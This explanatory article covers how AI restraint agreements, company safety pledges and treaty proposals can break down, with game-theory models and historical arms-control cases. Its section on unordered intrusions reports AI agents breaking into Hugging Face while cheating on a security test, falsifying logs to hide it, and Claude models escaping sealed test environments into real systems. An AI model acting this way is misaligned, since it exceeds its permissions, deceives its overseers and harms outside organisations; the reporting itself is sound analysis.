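# Norm erosion and retaliation in AI governance regimes

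## What restraint, breach and retaliation mean, and which AI rules exist

Norm erosion and retaliation are two ways an agreement to hold back can break down. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), states or companies would agree not to build systems they regard as too dangerous, even though they could build them and might profit. If one participant breaks the limit, the others may lose faith in the agreement and gradually stop complying, or they may retaliate, which can either preserve the agreement or end it.

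As of December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so nobody has yet seen such a treaty kept or broken. Researchers rely instead on arms control, the laws of war, trade disputes, domestic politics, laboratory games and formal models, all of which apply only partly to AI. For instance, satellites could count missile silos, but they can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a data centre's ordinary work.

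### Terms

A *norm of restraint* is a shared expectation that actors will not do something they are able to do and might gain from. Many armies could make poison gas, and nearly all of them expect one another not to use it. A *regime* is the set of rules, bodies and habits that govern one issue. For chemical weapons, it includes the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, its inspectorate in The Hague, and the habit of publicly condemning anyone who uses gas. A *breach*, which game theorists call a defection, is an act that breaks an agreed limit. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and investigators from the United Nations and the inspectorate concluded that its forces released sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

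*Norm erosion* is a lasting fall in how far a norm is accepted and followed, so a single breach is not enough. One norm that eroded was the naval powers' agreement in the 1930s that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before bringing its crew to safety. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, the United States did so in the Pacific within hours of Pearl Harbor, and by 1945 few commanders expected anyone to observe it.

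The treaty rule never lapsed, but when the Nuremberg tribunal tried Admiral Dönitz, the judges cited British and American conduct and declined to base his sentence on breaches of the rule. A rule can thus remain law after the norm behind it has gone. A norm can also hold without a rule in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, yet in the quarter-century after 1998 North Korea was the only state known to have set off a nuclear test. Norms weaken when people change their minds about what others will do, which can happen without any of the legal acts, such as withdrawal or expiry, that weaken rules.

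*Retaliation* is a harmful response to a breach, meant to punish it, offset it or deter the next one. In April 2025 the United States announced an extra 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. China called this a violation of trade rules and responded with its own 34 per cent tariff. *Escalation* is a sequence in which each response is larger or broader than the act it answers. Within ten days of the US announcement, the American rate had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese rate 125 per cent.

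### Why both sides are tempted

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why such agreements are fragile. Two sides, such as two governments, each choose once between restraint and pressing ahead with dangerous AI, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. Each side has four possible outcomes: *breakout* (T), a decisive lead over a rival that held back; *joint restraint* (C); an *open race* (R); or *waiting while the other advances* (S). The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Each cell gives the payoff to the side choosing the row.

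| | The other side restrains | The other side advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2.5 (C) | 0.6 (S) |
| **Advance** | 3.2 (T) | 1.0 (R) |

If the other side restrains itself, advancing yields a payoff of 3.2 and restraint yields 2.5. If the other side advances, advancing yields 1.0 and restraint yields 0.6. Advancing is better in both cases, so two governments that each reason correctly will both advance and get 1.0 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 2.5 each. Taking turns advancing while the other restrains itself would also be worse than mutual restraint, because each government would get 3.8 over two rounds (3.2 + 0.6) instead of 5.0.

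Trust does not solve the problem in this form. If a government thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, its expected gain from advancing is 0.7*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.3*p*. This is positive for every value of *p* and rises with *p*, so the more a government trusts its rival, the more it expects to gain by cheating. Something outside the table has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for breach. If the penalty reliably reduced the offender's payoff by more than 0.7, restraint would become the better reply to restraint. It therefore matters a great deal who checks compliance with the current rules and what happens after a breach.

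### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only international instrument on AI with serious fines. It binds companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. They must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, with lighter requirements for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test their models, partly by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps).

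The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These duties govern how a company builds and sells a model but do not limit what the model can do. The Act does not cover systems built solely for military or national security use, so a government secretly racing to build such systems would not breach it.

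The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds states. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. They have wide discretion over how to treat private companies, and the convention does not cover national defence. Each party reports to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss the report and make recommendations. The convention sets no penalty for a breach, and the parties settle disputes by negotiation.

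The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and a few more joined later, come closer to restraint as defined above. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to name the level of risk it would find intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risk below that level. But each company sets that level itself and judges whether its own systems have reached it. No outside body is responsible for checking, and a breach carries no sanction. Signatories can also rewrite their frameworks, and some have.

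President Trump and executives of six companies signed another voluntary text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his administration's preferred name for AI in general. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia; Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. The signatories accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under these terms, a company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team tests those controls, an external auditor tests them again, and a committee of independent directors receives the results and makes sure the company fixes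 any faults.

The external auditor is new, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so two signatories could pass audits that have little in common. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

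The two leading AI powers have agreed to even less with each other. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two governments' announcements together. They are nearly identical apart from the name, which is "SI" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese one, although the White House maintained that both sides had accepted the American term. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

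The channel does not require either government to stop any activity. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

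The channel could still help reduce the risk of mistaken retaliation. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the platform Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who argued that if agents like these entered Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have an obvious way to assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The article also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

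Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account the day after the meeting, telling an interviewer that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

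This understanding is the closest the two states have to a norm of restraint on AI, but its content is uncertain. Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would rule out a system that picks its own targets during an operation ordered by a general, while the second would allow it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appeared in no statement released after the talks, so no written text can settle which version holds. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

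The next occasion is the G20 summit near Miami, which WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump expected Xi to come in person, while Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) reported that he said only that China would send someone. Realitatea lists the main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies.

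None of these instruments sets a common limit on AI capability or computing power. A government or company can "advance", in the payoff table's sense, as fast as it likes without breaching any of them, unless it crosses a limit it set for itself at Seoul. Common limits on advancing have so far only been proposed.

### Two proposals for real limits

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every way, until 2040. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The post that launched the scenario (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. If the two governments don't act decisively, superintelligence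 arrives in the scenario in 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a system of checks based on hardware. The United States and China each first establish control over almost all the AI chips on their territory and move them into licensed data centres. The other country's auditors may inspect these sites to confirm that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. More auditors work in the chip factories and follow new chips to the licensed sites. The aim is for the United States to be confident that it can account for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, and for China to have the same visibility into American chips. The monitoring technology does not exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years to prepare.

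The plan is meant to deter breaches by deliberately creating "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's AI hardware if it accepts the loss of its own. On the illustrative payoffs, a government that expected to lose more than 0.7 from a strike would have no reason to break out, provided it believed the other side would accept the loss of its own hardware. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan describes surveillance and deterrence at length but contains no decision procedures.

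The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty that goes further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every state. The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban begins at a tenth of the scale at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have covered models already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which the paper puts at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

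The coalition would enforce these numbers by locating existing chips, tracking new ones and forbidding anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The paper assumes that neither of the two leading powers will trust the other's assurances, so each would also verify the other's compliance independently.

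A cap on computing would not limit AI capabilities for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate the requirement would fall a hundredfold in little more than four years, and a training run small enough to need no approval would then match one that the treaty had banned at the start. They therefore propose restricting research too and checking compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers among the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such work. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, and they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

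Under the draft, governments would respond to an open violation first with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offender's project by other means.

MIRI's case also puts the ranking of the four payoffs in doubt, because breakout is not worth winning if superintelligence built by present methods would probably kill everyone, including its makers. Suppose a government valued breakout at 2.0 instead of 3.2 and left the other three numbers alone. Restraint would then be the better choice whenever 2.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) exceeds 2.0*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*), which happens when the government puts *p*, the chance of the other side's restraint, above about 44 per cent. Its choice would now depend on how far it trusted the other side, which made no difference in the original game. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree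 to a halt. VOA reported that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, called the technology "almost completely good", which suggests that the American government still sees breakout as worth winning.

Both proposals keep the chips so that people can go on using the AI they already have. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that decided to violate the agreement might therefore build superintelligence quickly with hardware it already had, leaving others little time to intervene. They estimate that the same country might need a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

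## How restraint on AI development can be broken

A government could escape an AI agreement openly, by announcing that it was leaving. It could instead build in secret, redefine a key term, work through companies or data centres abroad, or keep inspectors out. Other governments might also accuse it of a breach it never intended, after an accident that looked like an attack. These six cases differ in what other governments would see, how soon they would see it, and whether the accused could deny it. Timing matters because every agreement has a *response window*, the time between the start of a breach and when responding no longer helps.

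### Six kinds of breach

*Open withdrawal or suspension* is the easiest to recognise because the government announces it. Many arms treaties let a member leave after a period of notice, so a government can end its restraint without breaking a rule. The United States gave Russia six months' notice in December 2001 before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Suspension is less clear-cut. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, although the treaty had no provision for suspension, and said it would still keep to the limits on warheads.

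Other governments may not notice *a secret advance* for years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous germ weapons programme. Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Moscow denied it until 1992. A secret AI project might leave even less time to respond, since the first clear sign could be the finished system, and by then it may be too late.

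*Reinterpretation of a threshold or definition* can happen openly, with the government admitting the act but denying that it is a breach. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty, which Washington had until then read as banning the development of space-based missile defences, permitted it if the defences used new physical principles. Other governments can object immediately, but they then have to win an argument about what the treaty's terms mean. There would be many such arguments over an AI treaty, because it would rely on terms like "training run" and "frontier model", whose meaning changes as engineers change their methods.

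A state can use *proxies*, such as a company or a foreign data centre, to do what it has promised not to do itself. Germany trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, out of reach of the inspectors who enforced the Treaty of Versailles. Outsiders would at first see only ordinary commerce, perhaps for months or years, and the government could say that the company had acted alone. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives two examples from the chip trade. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over the stated destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. China never agreed to the American export controls, so neither case shows it breaking a promise. But they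 suggest that a breach by proxy would be hard to prove, because an accuser would have to show both that the chips reached the rival's engineers and that the rival's government had arranged it.

*Refusal to cooperate with inspectors* becomes known within days, because the inspectors report it. The government can't deny it, but can give an innocent reason. North Korea turned nuclear inspectors away from two suspected waste sites in 1993, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. A government would have better excuses for keeping inspectors out of an AI data centre, since it holds trade secrets, customers' data and often military work.

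The victim of *an accident that looks deliberate* sees the damage at once but may not learn the cause for weeks. In March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake and took two days to admit it. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. India truthfully denied hostile intent, but it could have issued the same denial after a deliberate launch.

### What companies did with their pledges

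No state has yet accepted a limit on AI development that it could break in any of these ways. But companies have made promises, and three companies have since tested how firm their promises were.

The Seoul commitments of 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allow signatories' approaches to "evolve" if the signatories publish the changes and their reasons. This permission covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the best-known promise, in the fourth, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its own threshold. A signatory may therefore be within the rules if it drops a promise and explains why, but it breaks the promise if it quietly ignores it.

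Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. According to TIME, the card followed 22 days later with only a brief section on safety, and detailed results came on 28 April. Days after Google offered the model to all of its free users, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, explained that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model and would publish a card when it launched the production version.

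In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

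The Seoul text requires companies to report on their models' capabilities but sets no date, so the delay alone does not breach it. The charge better fits an earlier promise, made at the White House in July 2023, when Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art (Fortune, 2025). PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the late report broke only the "spirit" of the first Seoul paragraph, on assessing risk before deployment, but that Google "explicitly" broke the eighth, which requires signatories to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk. Google did not answer reporters' questions about this in April and named the institute in August. Since the eighth paragraph has no deadline either, even this charge depends on how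 long a company may stay silent. Google's case is still the closest of the three to a breach, and the word "experimental" made it partly a case of reinterpretation.

Other companies also released AI systems without safety reports. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and its Deep Research tool went 22 days without one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had not published a report for it by late August.

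OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes an exception under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", but the announcement doesn't specify what they would be more protective than.

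This restraint is conditional, so using the clause as written would not be a breach. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so others should be able to see when it uses the clause, but the company alone decides whether the conditions hold. The condition about overall risk may also be weak when it is most needed, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may seem to add little danger, and a third even less. Several companies with such clauses could lower their safeguards one after another while each follows its own rules.

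Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a political shift towards competitiveness and growth. Its third reason was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to announce that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because the announcement would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

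People disagree about whether Anthropic's old promise was ever unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause in the policy's footnotes. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, maintained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A reader commented in reply that an earlier account of such commitments promised delay "if needed", with no stated exception for cases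 where rivals did not delay.

Anthropic replaced the policy instead of using the escape clause, and it published its reasons. The Seoul text allows this, so the change counts as a revision, not a breach, though a large one. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements and would relax them if competitors did not match them, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. In the payoff table's terms, Anthropic went from restraining first to waiting for the other side.

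The new version also changed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show how it had reduced the risks if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to its log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model able to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If a state revised a treaty limit it was approaching, its rivals would suspect reinterpretation even if the new definition were better.

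In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of safety evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The later rewrite of its safety policy left existing protections in place and added public risk reports every three to six months. Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favourably, mainly because they thought these reports and a new public list of safety goals would make the company more open. They still worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

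### A pledge that a rival matched

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says such access is needed because tests on a finished model could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, is a candidate for this work. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might amount to little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

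Anthropic has begun to carry out its promise. It first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* questioned this choice because the two companies already ran a joint business group and Anthropic would pay for the work directly. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal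 was justified.

OpenAI has delivered a narrower arrangement for outside evaluators. In October, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the company had fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for their contacts with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company, and METR's first assessment will focus on a single large training run. Depending on the assessment, evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

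The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September. Judging by the published terms, he is right that they fall short, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and could still widen access.

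One company's promise led a competitor to act within about two months, with no law requiring it. But OpenAI matched a promise of openness. Admitting an evaluator burdens a company far less than pausing does, and neither company agreed to slow development as part of this pledge.

### Intrusions that no one ordered

After an attack, a foreign government would most want to know whether anyone had intended it, and even full access for evaluators would not answer that. The Hugging Face break-in was one of several intrusions in 2026. VOA reports that OpenAI's agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity during the break-in, and that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had entered outside organisations' real systems.

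Investigators normally treat concealment and coordination as signs of intent. Hundreds of agents acting together and covering their tracks would look to most victims like an organised attack, yet Tom's Guide describes the Hugging Face agents as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage operation against about thirty targets. A victim who traced either intrusion to the model behind it would have found an American product, whether its developer had lost control of it, as in the first case, or Chinese spies were using it, as in the second.

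A developer's nationality makes it more likely that another government will mistake the company's actions for those of its home state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go. A Chinese ministry that found an American company's AI agents in a power grid might reason the same way.

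These intrusions broke no agreement between states. But if a treaty banned autonomous attacks, the victim of a similar intrusion would have to decide whether it was an accident, a deliberate attack, or a deliberate attack presented as an accident. The accused company would hold the evidence that could settle the question, such as training records, instructions to the agents and staff messages. The new US–China incident channel could carry an explanation quickly, but the government receiving it would still have to decide whether to believe it.

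### Whether China would cheat

In an article published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They expect that courts and laws would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also say that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else while it sped up. They cite German violations of the Versailles treaty and the Soviet record under nuclear agreements as precedents.

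They also think effective inspection is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. According to a footnote, Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, and the two authors edited it. They conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and skilled people without seeking its consent.

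The history gives them some support. The Soviet Union deliberately cheated on one agreement for years with a vast germ weapons programme. But it kept the central bargain of another, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles with American inspectors present. The Versailles example fits their argument badly. By their own account, the other powers knew of Germany's violations but lacked the will to act, so the failure was in response rather than detection.

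Dodge and Hochberg offer no direct evidence of China's plans on AI. They infer an intention to cheat from its political system and its conduct in trade. The payoff table predicts that either government will cheat if nothing penalises it, whatever its political system, and Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty with the same suspicion of both. Dodge and Hochberg also cite smuggled chips as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, but the policy of denial they propose instead depends on tracking the same chips. If better policing could make denial work, it would also make a treaty easier to verify.

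Patell and Guest, writing five months before the article, question the idea of a fixed intention. Leaders change, and a leader's aims can change as power grows. A government might therefore sign an agreement in good faith and be tempted to break out of it years later, while one that signed cynically might come to find compliance worthwhile. Patell and Guest focus on how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Without such reassurance, they argue, a frightened rival might attack before the United States gained a decisive lead. Dodge and Hochberg's advice to race ahead leaves out this danger.

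Patell and Guest do not think reassurance is easy. If it stood to gain enough, an aggressive government could imitate a restrained one, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. A public promise would be convincing only if even an aggressive government expected to lose more than it gained by breaking it. Patell and Guest apply this test to American promises, but a Chinese promise not to build in secret would have to pass it too.

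## How norms weaken after they are broken

A breach erodes a norm only if other members also stop treating it as binding. Political scientists disagree about what causes that change. Some blame unpunished breaches, others blame the arguments governments use to defend breaches, and a few doubt that norms die at all. Their evidence comes from whaling, torture, naval warfare and international criminal justice.

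### The life cycle of norms and its reversal

Research on erosion grew out of a model of how norms begin. In 1998 the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a "life cycle" with three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. In the second stage, other governments follow quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that this happens once about a third of all states have joined, including those the norm cannot work without. In the last stage, people take the norm so much for granted that they stop debating it.

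The life cycle had no stage in which a norm declined. In 2009 Ryder McKeown added one, "norm regress", using American interrogation methods after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as his example. In his account, officials first argue openly that an accepted norm should give way, as the Bush administration did when it recast a humanitarian question as one of security. Their arguments damage the norm's standing at home. If liberal states then commit more violations, its standing abroad may suffer too. McKeown thought that a norm loses some force "just in virtue of being publicly challenged", even if its defenders win back most of the ground.

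The political scientist Charli Carpenter doubted much of this in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012). McKeown relied heavily on the American public's apathy, and Carpenter thought other governments' reactions were a better measure. She also asked why torture by a respected state should damage the norm and not only the state's reputation. Later evidence supports her choice of measure. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, found that the American challenge to the torture ban did not spread to a larger group of states and eventually stopped. Carpenter did agree with McKeown that breaking a rule and denying it differs from claiming that the rule doesn't apply, because a government that denies an act concedes that the act would be wrong.

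### Breaches that nobody punishes

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that a norm starts to erode when a state stops complying and nobody sanctions it. Other states see that the breach went unpunished and do the same. The norm no longer exists once governments stop describing the new practice as a breach.

Governments have good reasons to leave a breach unpunished. *The anti-mercenary norm and the market for combat force* (2021) examines eleven contracts for private combat forces between 2013 and 2019. Both those who broke the norm against mercenaries and those who complied gained by pretending that the norm was being followed. The violators got the fighters they wanted, while the others avoided the cost of imposing sanctions and the embarrassment of failing to impose them.

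Panke and Petersohn class the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare as one that disappeared. It first failed during the First World War. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone where it would sink merchant ships without warning, and justified this as a reprisal for the British blockade. American protests led Germany to hold back in 1916, but it resumed the campaign in February 1917, and the United States entered the war two months later. The naval powers then wrote the rule into a treaty in 1930 and a protocol in 1936, which Germany accepted.

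When war began in September 1939, German submarines had orders to obey the protocol. On the day Britain declared war, one captain torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. Germany denied responsibility, so it still regarded such an attack as something it could not admit. Britain armed its merchant ships, had them report submarines by radio and, from 1 October, told them to ram submarines. A surfaced submarine could no longer safely stop such a ship and wait for the crew to leave. Over the same weeks the German navy permitted attacks on ships that used their radios, then on armed ships, and then on all enemy merchant ships. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink every ship it found in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. In August Germany declared a zone around Britain in which it would also sink neutral ships without warning.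 Both sides in Europe had set precedents by the time the United States began its own campaign in the Pacific.

This history only partly fits the idea that norms collapse when violations go unpunished, because Germany's opponents did respond. Some of their responses also weakened the rule, which assumed merchant ships were harmless. HCSS's *From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (2021), a Dutch study of Western answers to hybrid attacks, warns that governments often overlook how their countermeasures can set precedents that undermine existing norms. The submarine rule collapsed during total war, when governments had the least reason to hold back, so an AI limit would probably collapse more slowly in peacetime.

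A norm under attack may also shrink without disappearing. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) compared six cases and found that the outcome depends first on whether the challengers are stronger than the defenders. If they are, a precise norm disappears when its surroundings change, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives but covers less. The submarine rule matches the pattern for disappearance, since it specified exactly what a captain had to do, and radio and armed merchant ships had made that dangerous. Panke and Petersohn call their cases illustrative, so the cases show how a norm can disappear without establishing how often this happens.

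### A cascade among ten members

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a tiny difference between two groups can decide whether a breach spreads. Suppose each of an agreement's ten members will defect once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one member at each. The member with a threshold of 0 defects first, which leads the member with a threshold of 1 to defect, and so on until all ten have defected. If the second member's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first member would defect.

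If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the member at 0 still defects, but one defection is no longer enough to make anyone else defect, so the other nine members keep the agreement. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer who saw just the results would conclude that one group despised the norm and the other respected it, although the two groups have almost identical thresholds.

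The agreement that survived is still fragile. Suppose that after the first defection, the others mistake an accident for a defection by the most loyal member, which has a threshold of 9. They now count two defectors, so both members with a threshold of 2 defect. If the accused member then proves its innocence, three real defectors remain. That is enough for the member with a threshold of 3 to defect, and the rest follow one at a time, ending with the accused member. To prevent this, the accused member would have had to prove its innocence before the two members with a threshold of 2 acted.

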